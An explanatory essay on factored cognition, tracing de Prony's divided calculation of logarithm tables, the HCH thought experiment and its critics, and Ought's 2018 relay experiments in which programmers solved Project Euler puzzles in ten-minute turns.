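# How far reasoning can be split among people who do not see the whole problem

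## Splitting a problem among people who do not see the whole

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by combining small, mostly independent contributions from agents who do not know the whole problem. The agents are usually people and, in recent experiments, sometimes language models. The term is recent, and is the title of a project by Ought, a research non-profit in San Francisco that wanted to train machines to deliberate. The only concrete way Ought knew to get training examples was to record people reasoning in many small, explicit steps, each in a narrow context. Nobody has settled how much thinking people can do this way, but they can certainly do some, and did so long before the term existed. In the 1790s, a government office in Paris calculated the largest logarithm tables yet made, and most of the people who filled in the figures needed only to add and subtract.

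### De Prony's logarithm tables

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and before calculating machines, astronomers, surveyors and navigators looked them up in tables. The French Revolution's metric reform divided the quarter-circle into 100 parts instead of 90, so the old trigonometric tables no longer fitted. Gaspard de Prony, an engineer who ran the national land-survey office, received an order for new ones and for the logarithms of all whole numbers up to 200,000. In an 1824 speech, *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he recalled that with the older methods he could not hope to live long enough to finish. He found a solution in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*, which he came across in a bookshop and opened, by his own account at random, at the chapter on how pin-makers divide their labour.

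De Prony sorted his staff into three groups. Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas and calculated some fundamental numbers. Seven or eight calculators trained in analysis turned the formulas into starting values, which they wrote on the top line of each large ruled sheet. Clerks filled in the lines below. They had to know addition and subtraction and write legibly, and de Prony says that almost none of them understood the theory behind the work.

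The number of clerks is less certain than most retellings suggest. In his speech, de Prony put it at 70 or 80. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, found that de Prony had written 60 or 80 in 1801 and between 150 and 200 in 1832, while the office's staff lists suggest no more than 20 or 25 at any one time. Roegel's rough calculation makes the low figure believable. Calculating about 400,000 values twice, at 100 correct values per person per day, would take 8,000 days of work, which 16 people could finish in 500 days. Peaucelle (2012), in *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française*, counts eight mathematicians and fifteen calculators. The lists are more trustworthy than the speech because every clerk's signature in the tables matches a name in the salary records.

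Untrained clerks could do the work because of the method of differences. Take the squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16. Subtract each from the next and the results, called first differences, are 1, 3, 5, 7. Subtract those from each other in the same way and every second difference is 2. A clerk can now run the procedure backwards. From the last square, 16, the last first difference, 7, and the constant 2, the clerk gets 7 + 2 = 9 and then 16 + 9 = 25. The next line needs 9 + 2 = 11 and 25 + 11 = 36. On a sheet the work looks like this, with the top line supplied and the clerk responsible for the rest:

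| Line | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top line | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | 2 |

The clerk never multiplies, and need not know that the column contains squares.

The differences between logarithms never become exactly constant, but over a short stretch of the table the higher differences change so little that one can treat the last of them as fixed. The trained calculators therefore worked out exact starting values, called pivots, at regular intervals, and the clerks filled the gaps between them. Using a formula of the mathematician Lagrange, the calculators could find all the differences at a pivot without first calculating the neighbouring logarithms. From 10,000 to 200,000 there were 950 pivots, spaced 200 numbers apart. De Prony estimated that formulas supplied at most about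 1 per cent of the roughly 2.3 million numbers in the tables, and that the clerks produced the rest.

The stretches had to be short because small errors grow from line to line. If someone writes 3 instead of 2 as the second difference of the squares, the value after p lines is too large by p(p − 1)/2, which is 1 after two lines and 19,900 after two hundred. The same multipliers apply to logarithms, where even a well-calculated pivot has a tiny rounding error in each of its differences. An error in the third difference is multiplied by 1,313,400 after 200 lines. A clerk had no means of working out how many digits to carry, so the planners set 14 places for the logarithm, 16 for the first difference, and more for the higher differences, so that 12 places would still be correct at the foot of the sheet.

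So about a dozen people understood the whole problem. Later writers have tended to focus on the clerks, because Charles Babbage, the English designer of calculating machines, proposed to replace them with a machine. Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, argues that the trained calculators in the middle deserve the most attention, since they broke a complicated formula down into simple steps that others could follow.

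Two sets of clerks did every calculation independently, and the calculators could compare the last line of each stretch with the next pivot. These checks catch a clerk's slips but are weaker against faulty instructions, because two clerks who follow the same faulty instruction will agree. Roegel found the two surviving manuscripts nearly identical, including their errors, and connects many of their oddities with rules that nobody had properly specified, such as how many digits to use and which difference to hold constant. In some stretches the clerks rounded before each addition, while in others they kept a hidden extra digit and rounded later. Adding and subtracting seem to need no explanation, and de Prony probably noticed too late how much he had left unspecified.

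Peaucelle calls the project a failure and accuses de Prony of passing over his own lapses in the quality of the figures. It certainly failed as a publishing venture, since the revolutionary paper money collapsed, the printer stopped, and the full tables stayed in manuscript. But the divided calculation can fairly be called a success, despite some flaws. The office began in 1793 and had the main tables by about mid-1796, on Roegel's dating. The astronomer Delambre used them to check another set of tables, and in 1891 the French army's geographical service published an eight-place extract.

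Nobody measured how much extra labour the split required. One suggestive comparison is with Hobert and Ideler, who used much the same method for a smaller decimal table published in Berlin in 1799. On certain days they obtained 300 results, while fifteen of de Prony's calculators reportedly produced 600 a day. If the two men worked alone, each produced 150 results on those days, compared with 40 for each of de Prony's calculators. The ratio is weak evidence, because Hobert and Ideler needed far fewer decimals, were reporting good days, and may have had help.

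### The terms and the four stages

A few terms make this case easier to compare with less tidy ones. *Decomposition* is the division of a problem into sub-tasks, or the resulting set of sub-tasks. A *self-contained sub-task* is one that a person can solve without knowing the original problem. *Global context* is knowledge of the overall problem, the other sub-tasks and how they fit together. There is a *dependence* between two sub-tasks when the answer to one affects the right answer to the other. *Assembly* is combining the answers to the sub-tasks into an answer to the original problem.

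In de Prony's tables, each line in a stretch depends on the line above it, back to the pivot where the stretch starts. The stretches do not depend on each other, because each has its own pivot. De Prony gave each whole stretch to one person. Roegel points out that this differs from Smith's pin factory, where each worker performs a different operation and passes the half-made pin to the next. Nearly all of de Prony's clerks performed the same operation on different parts of the table, and no clerk had to make sense of another's unfinished work.

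Splitting a problem has four stages: dividing, briefing, working and assembling. Dividing means choosing where to cut the problem, which in Paris took good mathematicians. Briefing means telling each worker what to do, which de Prony did with a printed form that had the top line filled in and column headings showing whether to add or subtract. The form was a good brief, but its omissions caused the trouble over rounding. The working stage was long and dull, and de Prony speaks of 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions per clerk per day.

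Assembly, by contrast, took almost no thought, because the finished sheets, placed in order and bound in seventeen volumes, were the answer. Few problems can be assembled so easily. Suppose a company wants to know whether to open a second factory, and asks one person to forecast demand, another to research local wages and a third to estimate the cost of transport. Someone still has to weigh the three findings against each other to decide whether to build, and that person needs to understand much of the whole problem. Splitting a task can make the middle easy while leaving the hard part to whoever divides it or whoever assembles the results.

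Ordinary teamwork is different because everyone knows the goal. An engineer who designs a bearing for a bridge has some idea of what will cross it and can telephone a colleague if a drawing looks wrong. People use such knowledge to correct errors, mostly unnoticed. Even a vague instruction is often good enough, because the person who receives it can guess what the sender meant. De Prony's clerk lacked this knowledge, so if he had been given a 3 where a 2 belonged, he would have carried the error through two hundred lines of otherwise correct addition.

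De Prony thought that ignorance did no harm. He remembered that the least intelligent clerks produced the sheets with the fewest errors. He was their employer, recalling this after thirty years and without figures, so the claim is open to doubt. Even if it is true, it concerns a task whose instructions left the clerks almost nothing to decide.

People can also lack the whole for different reasons, and different things would help them. Sometimes they have too little time. A programmer who gets ten minutes with a stranger's half-finished code may be free to open every file but still have to hand it over before understanding any of it. Clear notes from the previous person help a lot here. Sometimes a rule limits how much each worker may read. Somebody can look up any page of the full text, but each person sees only a small amount, so somebody has to choose which passages to show without necessarily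 knowing what the others contain. And sometimes a worker receives one part and has no access to the rest, as when each member of a committee has seen different evidence. The members can combine what they have only by telling each other about it, and more time or careful reading will not help. De Prony's clerks had only their own part, but seeing the other sheets would have helped them little because they also lacked the mathematics.

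### Parts that interact weakly

Only some problems can be split cleanly. The usual term for these is *nearly decomposable*, which Herbert Simon, the American economist and cognitive scientist, used for systems whose parts interact only weakly. Agre and Horswill's *Lifeworld Analysis* recounts his example of a building, where walls reduce the effect that activity in one room has on the next. Some interaction remains, since a neighbour's hammering can be heard through the wall, but it is weak enough that one can keep reading.

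Simon had come to the subject from the study of organisations. According to Agre and Horswill, he argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that people in organisations cannot make fully rational decisions because they lack the knowledge and time, and that organisations do well anyway because they surround each member with a structure that makes the decisions good enough. The division of labour spares people from mastering every task. Fixed procedures, of which De Prony's printed form is a very pure example, spare them from inventing their own.

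Toy blocks give a simple example of what goes wrong when the parts of a problem interact strongly. In the 1970s the computer scientist Gerald Sussman studied block-stacking tasks and classified the ways sub-tasks interfere with each other. Suppose the goal is a tower with block A on block B and block B on block C. "Put A on B" and "put B on C" look like separate sub-tasks that could be given to two people. But if the first person finishes first, the second finds A on top of B and has to either undo the first person's work or lift both blocks at once. Both instructions are correct, but neither includes the order in which they should be done, and only someone who knew both goals could have foreseen that the order mattered.

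Agre and Horswill focus more on why everyday tasks so seldom interfere with each other. They argue that people partly create this weak interaction by arranging their surroundings to keep tasks apart. Cooks prepare different dishes on different stretches of the counter. A screwdriver does not stay stuck to the last screw, so it is free for the next job at once. A stove burner does stay occupied, and a cook with too many dishes runs into trouble, but the usual remedy is to have enough burners so that the cook doesn't have to work out a schedule.

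That fits de Prony's tables rather well. A table calculated by differences from a single starting point would be one long chain, with every line depending on all the lines before it. The pivots break the chain, but the trained calculators had to work them out. With fewer pivots, the clerks would have carried their errors further, and with more, the experts would have had more to calculate. With a pivot on every line, the clerks would have had nothing left to do. The choice of 200 was a compromise, and only a person who understood both sides of it could have made it sensibly.

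Agre and Horswill remark that one assumes a task is decomposable unless one has reason to believe otherwise. Someone who divides a problem without having seen all of it will often have no such reason, and will unknowingly separate parts that depend on each other.

### Carrying out a split and finding one

Whether people can carry out a given split without seeing the whole problem is a separate question from whether they can find the split without seeing it.

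De Prony's tables are good evidence on the first question, but only for a problem with exact rules and an almost complete brief. They are no evidence on the second, because the people who divided the problem understood it thoroughly. De Prony had written about differences in 1790, before he had the commission, some of the best mathematicians in France helped him, and the interpolation technique went back to the seventeenth century.

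The second question matters because it determines how large a problem splitting can handle. If somebody must understand the whole problem before anyone can divide it, splitting saves labour, possibly a lot of it, but the problem can be no larger than one planner can understand. To solve larger problems, people would have to split up the work of dividing them too. Ought's introductory thought experiment requires this, because each helper has fifteen minutes and can pass tasks on to further helpers.

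Splitting a problem among people who do not see the whole is hard to test informally. As of its July 2018 progress report, Ought had tried its question-splitting software only with single users, each of whom built the whole tree of questions alone. Someone working this way remembers the original question while answering the smaller ones, even if the screen does not show it, and fills the gaps in a bad brief from memory. Ought therefore planned an experiment with about five participants to learn how much harder decomposition becomes when people are isolated from one another.

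What such an experiment shows depends partly on who wrote the sub-tasks and what that person had seen. If an experimenter who already knew the solution wrote them, a success shows only that people can carry out a good split. A failure is harder to interpret, because the workers may have lacked context they needed, or the problem may have been split in the wrong place.

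## An unlimited tree of fifteen-minute helpers

In fifteen minutes with a computer, you can answer many questions that take a bit of research. You usually can't answer one about a branch of physics you have never heard of, because the time runs out before you learn what the words mean. Ought imagines that during your fifteen minutes you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as capable and motivated as you are and also has fifteen minutes, but it works so fast that you see its answer at once. Each copy can also use 100 copies of its own, and so on down. Ought asks what such a tree could do and which tasks, if any, it could never do.

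### Counting the helpers

There are 100 helpers on the first level, 10,000 on the second and 1,000,000 on the third. Each person in the tree works for only fifteen minutes, but the helpers on the third level alone work a total of 250,000 hours, or 125 working years of 2,000 hours.

The person at the top also has only fifteen minutes. If they use all 100 tasks, they have nine seconds per task to write the question and read the reply. The 125 years of work therefore reach them as a hundred very short messages, and they never see anything the helpers left out.

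*Humans Consulting HCH* (Paul Christiano, 2018) removes the limit on depth. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and a board member of Ought, imagines a man called Hugh who can put questions to a machine. The machine answers each one exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

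AI researchers wanted such a tree because a machine trained on its small steps could repeat them often enough to get further than any one person. They hoped the result would still reflect human judgement, since each step would be one a sensible person might take.

Richard Kennaway, a reader of Christiano's essay, asked how the consulting stops. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, there is an infinite tower of Hughs and none of them does any work. Another reader, Vaniver, suggested that Hugh should answer whatever he can and split only what he cannot. Given a conjecture to prove, he might see that he could prove it using three smaller results, and ask for a proof of each. The Hugh who gets the first result may ask for three still smaller ones, and so on until a Hugh can write down a proof without help. Vaniver added that the tree might prove the same small result thousands of times,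 in branches that share no information. Christiano agrees that if the questions do not get smaller, the definition no longer determines the answer.

### Any computation can be split

In one sense, the claim that reasoning can be split is trivially true. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, showed this with the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language in which everything is a function and the only operation is applying one function to another. It can still express anything a computer can calculate.

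According to Ought's progress report *Foundations*, Elkins wrote a question-answering program that stored what a person did in each situation and reused it when the situation came up again. He then answered the question "What does this evaluate to?" for two short expressions. The first, (λx.x)(λy.y), takes a function that returns its input unchanged and applies it to another function of the same kind. In the second, (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), a function receives two inputs and returns the first. After that, the program could evaluate every other expression without human help, including exponentiation and infinite loops. Two examples were probably enough because the language has only three kinds of expression (variables, functions, and functions applied to something), and a person who follows the rules through both examples meets every case.

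People who know nothing of the purpose could therefore carry out any computation, one step each. But they would be following a program, as de Prony's clerks followed his printed form, and somebody has to write the program. If a tree of helpers fails at a problem, it will be because they could not work out the right procedure in fifteen-minute pieces, since they could certainly have followed it.

The results from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how fast the time or memory they need grows with their size, have the same weakness. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asked which problems trees like HCH can solve. He replaced the human with any procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning that doubling the size of a problem multiplies the work by at most a fixed factor. He first proved that a tree whose members exchange plain messages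 can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. In July 2020, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he extended this result to every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. If the members can also send pointers, which are short references to material too long to copy out, such as a whole book, the tree can settle any yes-or-no question that some program can settle in finite time.

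Suppose, for example, that a computer needs a trillion steps to solve a problem, and a helper has to say what is in one memory cell after the last step. The answer depends on only a few facts about the previous step, so the helper asks other helpers for those facts and combines their answers. Those helpers do the same, and so on back to step 0, where a helper can read the cell's contents from the original problem. Every question is short, because even the largest step number has only thirteen digits. But the number of helpers multiplies at each of the trillion levels.

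Hubinger's proofs also require every step to be correct. His "human" follows a fixed procedure exactly, and the machine that stands in for the helpers below always gives the best possible answer. If one contribution in 10,000 is wrong, a tree of a million contributions has about a hundred wrong ones, a case the proofs do not cover. Hubinger treats the proofs as something like analogies, useful for comparing proposals in theory.

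So the open question is whether people can split hard problems into steps they understand, at a bearable cost.

### One thinker's small steps

One reason to think helpers can split up a problem is that a person working alone already seems to do so. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, asks his readers to multiply 12 by 17 in their heads and note down every thought. Most don't see the answer immediately and are more likely to think 10 × 17 = 170, then 2 × 17 = 34, then 170 + 34 = 204. Harth believes that people solve untidier problems in much the same way. Someone choosing a Christmas present for a friend, for example, asks themselves what her hobbies are or what she has been complaining about.

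*Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026) bases an economic theory of reasoning on the assumption that people can know any number of facts but can combine only a few at once. Psychologists have long held a similar view, estimating the limit at about seven items in 1956 and closer to four in 2001.

Their example is Mr. Green, who has a gain of $400,000 on an asset and can sell it this year, when his income is $100,000, or next year, when it will be $200,000. The ordinary tax is 30 per cent of his income plus 15 per cent of the gain. There is also a minimum tax, which is 25 per cent of whatever his income and gain together exceed $100,000 by. Each year he pays the larger of the two. Nothing is hidden, yet almost nobody can read the answer off these facts. In steps, it takes only simple arithmetic:

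| | Sell this year | Sell next year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tax, this year | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Minimum tax, this year | $100,000 | $0 |
| Ordinary tax, next year | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Minimum tax, next year | $25,000 | $125,000 |
| Total he pays | $160,000 | $155,000 |

Waiting saves him $5,000. If he were in a hurry, he might notice that the ordinary tax is 15 per cent of the gain in either year, decide that the timing makes no difference, and sell now.

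Eight people could fill in the first four rows, one cell each, without knowing about Mr. Green's decision. To that extent the theory supports factored cognition. But Akerlof and colleagues give their thinker "scarce RAM but a vast hard drive", and the helpers have no such hard drive. When Mr. Green finishes a step, he still knows all the other facts and can go back for one he overlooked, which a helper who has filled in one cell cannot do. The thinker also needs the right concepts, such as the total tax over both years. Without them, even a person with plenty of capacity would struggle to put the facts together. In the table those concepts are the row labels, and someone who understood the whole problem had to write them.

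### Intuition and years of practice

Some thinking does not seem to come in steps. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who is fairly hopeful about factored cognition, names "magic flashes of intuition" as the hard cases. The usual example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, and *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a 2019 essay, retells a well-known story about him. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, and the numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. The task is to find n and x, given that n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that gave the solution for every street length that has one. When his friend Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, he said that he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

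Such an answer is easy to check. The puzzle reduces to x² = n(n + 1)/2, and with n = 288 and x = 204 both sides equal 41,616. The essay's author accepts that people can check Ramanujan's results in explicit verbal steps but doubts that such steps could have produced them.

The street puzzle is a weak example of this, because 451 helpers could each test one value of n, and the one given 288 would find the answer without any insight. But they would not find the continued fraction, which gives the answers for infinitely many streets. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, and it is hard to see what list of candidates anyone could have worked through to find them.

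Harth replies in *Intuition* that intuition is not a special kind of thinking, because all thinking is made of single steps whose workings are hidden. He calls these steps cognitive primitives and says Ramanujan's were unusually powerful. People use the word "intuition", he argues, when they cannot explain a result afterwards. You can't explain how your brain works out where a ball will land either, but nobody calls catching it intuition, because nobody feels that it needs explaining.

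If Harth is right, the flash itself is no obstacle, because it takes far less than fifteen minutes and a helper who happened to be Ramanujan could have it. In the discussion under *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, one commenter said that Ramanujan's thought processes were not wholly different from those of other brilliant mathematicians, and that anyone who could imitate today's best should be able to imitate him.

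However, Harth thinks such primitives come mostly from talent and experience, often years of it, and nobody can pass them on in a note. The helpers in the tree are copies of whoever asked the question, so if that person is not a mathematician, none of the helpers are either. In *Intuition*, Harth grants that starting with an expert gives the tree a respectable stock of primitives, but he does not think the tree could add much to it.

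Christiano is more hopeful. A reader asked him to imagine a tree with ten levels, where each person has one day and can ask ten questions, and to name the hardest problem it could solve. Such a tree provides more than a billion days of work. He guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader answered that one day is not even enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what someone at each level would do in a typical day. Christiano did not reply. Without such a description, his estimate is hard to treat as more than a hunch.

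Harth's second objection would apply even to a tree of experts. Good questions usually come out of earlier answers, so a thinker has to keep alternating between asking and solving. In his rough model, each answer adds a fraction c to what you already understand, so t answers multiply your understanding by (1 + c)ᵗ. With c at 10 per cent, ten answers multiply it by about 2.6 and a hundred by almost 14,000. A person who stays with one problem for years can go through a huge number of these rounds, while each helper has to stop after a few. Harth concedes that real progress is far more uneven, and the formula isn't based on data, but most people who have worked on something difficult will recognise the pattern.

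The natural reply is to delegate the choice of questions too. The person at the top first asks, "What approach should we take to this problem?", and then asks someone else to carry out the suggested approach. Harth doubts that this helps much, because finding the best question may be about as hard as solving the problem. A helper who suggests the next question halfway through also needs to know everything the others have found so far, and somebody has to write it all down.

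He predicted with 85 per cent confidence that Ought would fail to show people solving something like the hardest exercise in a textbook if none of them knew the material and each had at most thirty minutes. One reply was that nobody had expected a small group of people to do this without extra tricks. From early on, Ought had talked about storing solutions for reuse and automating parts of the tree, which would make much larger trees possible. It had also chosen tasks where success would be informative, rather than ones where failure would refute the idea. This is a reasonable defence of Ought, but it makes the idea harder to test, because if only enormous trees can solve such exercises, no affordable experiment with people could count against it.

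### Yudkowsky's and Wentworth's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticised Christiano's whole approach in 2018, in a summary that MIRI published with some of Christiano's replies. His main complaint was that the scheme left too much open. Christiano had an answer to every difficulty he raised, but each answer seemed to Yudkowsky to make another difficulty worse. He could not find a concrete arrangement in which everything worked at once.

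Short messages are easy to check but carry little context, while longer ones take up more of the helpers' fifteen minutes with reading. Christiano describes a similar conflict, in which a more guarded human makes the tree less capable but more likely to serve that human's interests. He does not claim to know whether a prudent person could have both.

The best way to answer a complaint like Yudkowsky's is to specify the details and run the experiment. Ought did this with people, limiting the minutes each person had or the characters they could read and write.

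Yudkowsky also thought it was asking a lot for a machine's imitation of a person to stay clever and decent as one small part of an enormous bureaucracy. Later critics answered that progress in language models had made good imitation look much more achievable than it did in 2018. Neither point matters much for trees made of actual people.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 piece, which he called a rant and warned was deliberately one-sided, that the experiment hardly needs running because companies already run it every day. He describes HCH as an infinite bureaucracy, and real bureaucracies work badly even though most of the people in them are trying to help. He thinks this is because people are bad at dividing a problem into parts that need to share little information. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth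 expects that an owner who was also an expert on contracts would usually write a much better one than the two of them together. He also pointed to Ought's relay experiments, in which people who took short turns on programming puzzles mostly failed.

One commenter, who had worked on many engineering teams, argued that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and come to understand much of the same material. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem is a different algorithm, and somebody has to know enough about both to notice. He was sure the project would collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time instead.

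Shah replied that a tree of copies would differ from a company in important ways. The copies would all want the same thing, and they could work out good rules for cooperating once, after which every copy would know them, whereas a company has to train each new employee. The tree could also be far larger. If each member asks two questions and the tree grows by 100 levels, it has about 2¹⁰⁰ members, or a 1 followed by thirty zeros, and nobody has any experience of organisations that size. Wentworth answered this last point by saying that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one would need a reason to expect the trend to reverse.

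Wei Dai, who is himself sceptical of HCH, observed that economists' explanations of waste in organisations nearly all depend on people having different interests. If people shared the same goals, most of the waste should disappear, at least in the models. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who mostly did share a goal, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. This is one man's recollection, but it is closer to the case in question than the economic models are. Wentworth also feared that people would pass a persuasive mistake up the tree more readily than a dull truth, however good their intentions. A helper who sees only one step of an argument may be unable to spot the flaw.

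Part of the disagreement is about how much splitting has to achieve. Wentworth accepts that some problems split well, and gives production lines and competitive markets as examples. He was arguing against a plan for making AI safe that needs nearly every sub-problem to be splittable, so a single exception could make the plan fail. An exception matters far less if the aim is only to find out how much people can do this way.

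The relay results favour Wentworth less than he suggests, because Shah had expected them too. Before anyone had tried the relay, Shah wrote that one of the harder puzzles looked close to impossible in ten-minute turns, and guessed that splitting it would take more than fifty times as long as solving it alone. He thought that on an easier puzzle the fifth person might well ignore the notes and work out the answer themselves. He later said he would have been considerably more optimistic with thirty minutes per person.

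## Relay experiments with programs and wheels

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers solve puzzles in a relay. Each programmer had ten minutes on a puzzle, then passed only their work and notes to someone who had not seen any earlier work on it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had the idea, and Ben Goldhaber built the software and ran the games.

The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually need some insight and then a working program. A player working alone would have taken 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The first player in a chain received only the problem, and wrote notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Each later player received the same document and editor, with whatever earlier players had left in them. The chain ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website can check automatically.

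The players could read everything, so they lacked only time. But nobody had divided the problem for them, so unlike de Prony's clerks, they had to find the sub-tasks as well as do them.

### Four problems out of forty

The 103 programmers who volunteered worked for about 48 hours. They started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people, and solved four. Ought's progress report of December 2018 also lists four solved problems, but it lists 98 users, 281 attempts, about 47 hours, and 25 problems with at least five attempts.

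The relay solved four of the forty problems, but most problems got little time. The chain on one problem ran to 41 players. If that chain is part of the 281 attempts, the other 39 problems shared about 240 turns, or roughly an hour each. In the December figures, fifteen problems had four attempts or fewer, which is at most 40 minutes. One person would have needed up to 90 minutes, so even a relay that wasted no time would have left many of these problems unsolved.

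The organisers declined to say how much slower a relay is than one person, partly because they had no control group of people solving the same problems alone. For the 36 unsolved problems, they knew only how long people had tried, not how long a solution would have taken. Most players took part in only a few problems, so they had little chance to improve, and a more practised group might have found better ways to divide the work. Ought also found that the players differed greatly in skill and that some could not have solved these problems alone even with unlimited time. When a chain that includes such players fails, it is hard to attribute the failure to splitting the work. Because the organisers had not made a rigorous comparison, they concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

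Goldhaber said later that the experiment had not been very informative on the larger question. He could not tell whether the groups had difficulty because of the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software. That seems right, so Wentworth probably gave the relay too much weight when he cited it as evidence that people are bad at dividing problems. The relay is more useful for its details, because the organisers kept the notes and the code and could see where chains got stuck.

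### A sub-task that needs no context

One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Order doesn't matter, so 60 + 40 and 40 + 60 count as one way. For 5 instead of 100, there are six ways: 4 + 1, 3 + 2, 3 + 1 + 1, 2 + 2 + 1, 2 + 1 + 1 + 1, and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

Splitting the problem by the first number in the sum gives the wrong total, even when every helper counts correctly. If the first number is 1, the rest must add up to 4. If it is 2, the rest must add up to 3, and so on. So four helpers count the ways to make 4, 3, 2 and 1, where a number standing alone also counts as a way. They correctly report 5, 3, 2 and 1. These add up to 11, which is too high because the split counts some sums twice. For example, it counts 4 + 1 as both "4, then 1" and "1, then 4". No helper could have noticed the double counting, since each of them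 saw only one number.

The usual remedy is to put a second number into the question. Let p(n, k) be the number of ways to write n using no number larger than k. Each of these sums either contains a k or it doesn't. If it doesn't, it is one of the p(n, k − 1) sums that use only smaller numbers. If it does, take one k away, and what remains is a way to write n − k using no number larger than k. Therefore

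p(n, k) = p(n, k − 1) + p(n − k, k).

There is one way to write 0, which is to use no numbers at all, and one way to write any n with nothing but ones. If k is larger than n, the last term is zero. A sum of at least two positive integers that makes 5 cannot contain a 5, so the answer to the small version of the puzzle is p(5, 4):

| Largest number allowed | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
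|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| k = 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| k = 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Each cell in row k is the number directly above it plus the number k places to its left, if there is one. The 6 in the corner is 5 + 1. One of de Prony's clerks could have filled in the table without knowing what it was for. For 100, the table has 99 rows and 101 columns, which is about ten days' work at the pace de Prony reported, and the corner cell contains 190,569,291. A programmer given the rule can write it in a few lines of code well within ten minutes.

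But whoever wrote the rule had already done the difficult part. They had to see that the obvious split counts some sums twice and that limiting the largest number prevents this. That required thinking about how the pieces fit together, which the person filling in the table never does. In a relay, somebody has to have this idea within ten minutes, including reading time, and explain it clearly enough that the next player uses it.

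### What the players passed on

One player said afterwards that the experience felt much like returning to their own project after dropping it for a while. Without notes on what they had tried and, above all, on what to do next, they had to work it out again. On some problems they could follow the solution so far. On others they opened a ten-page document that listed everything anyone had tried but did not include a next step, and a few times they needed the full ten minutes just to read it.

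The players felt they made the most progress when the notes named a step they could carry out. In one problem about prime numbers, the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A player could write that test in one turn without understanding the rest of the problem. Like the table above, the test is a good sub-task because the request is complete in itself and the person who writes the code can check it on numbers already known to be prime or not.

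Players also found ways to make the notes quicker to read. In the early rounds they began labelling their contributions in square brackets and striking through ideas they had given up, so that later players knew what to skip. On a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, the document became so messy that some players used their turns to tidy it and write out the next steps. In its progress report, Ought similarly recommended that players spend part of each turn preparing the next one, for example by restating the problem more simply. It also recommended writing tests for the sub-problems and keeping a task list showing which tasks were ready to do and which were still too vague. All this seems sensible, but Ought did not claim to have learned anything substantial about which strategies work best.

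The chain does better if each player stops working on the puzzle early and writes notes for the next player. This goes against a programmer's instincts, because a player who wants to solve the puzzle will spend all ten minutes on it. Ought observed that people usually needed several attempts to get a feel for this.

A reader of the results suggested that one player in every few should only organise the notes. The player quoted above replied that the people on at least one problem had thought of this themselves. In their experience, tidy notes helped less than steps that could be understood without knowing the whole problem, and such steps did not always exist. Finding a bug, for example, often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

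### The bug that outlasted 41 players

The chains' results varied a great deal. On a problem called Prize Strings, the players built on each other's work and had the right answer after three attempts. Seven people made real progress on Empty Chairs, which involves more mathematics, but did not finish. On A Scoop of Blancmange, thirteen attempts ended with an answer that was off by 0.00000001, which the website does not accept.

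The longest chain worked on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, each digit differs from its neighbours by one, as in 45656. A pandigital number contains all ten digits. The task is to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that are both. There are too many to list, so a solver builds them digit by digit and keeps ten yes-or-no marks to record which digits have appeared. One line in the relay's program set the mark for the number's first digit to "no", so the program would accept a number only if its first digit appeared again later.

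The line was still there when the last of the 41 players finished. By then they had worked for almost seven hours in total, about a seventh of all the work in the experiment. The organisers think the bug probably contributed to the failure, and that players could not find it because the problem and the program were too large to understand in ten minutes.

A bug like this is hard to see because it does not make the program crash. The count comes out too low, but none of the players knows what it should be. The line also doesn't look wrong to someone who reads only that line. Whether "no" is a mistake depends on what the marks mean, and that information is in another part of the program or known only to a player who has already left.

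A small test would have exposed the error. The only ten-digit number that is both a step number and pandigital is 9876543210, since the same digits in rising order would begin with a zero. A correct program therefore gives 1 for ten-digit numbers. A program that forgets the first digit gives 0, because the 9 doesn't appear again later in the number. The test takes a minute, and a stranger who knew only the two definitions could supply it. But a player has to suspect the code before asking for the test, and someone who inherits a long program and has ten minutes will be inclined to extend it rather than check it.

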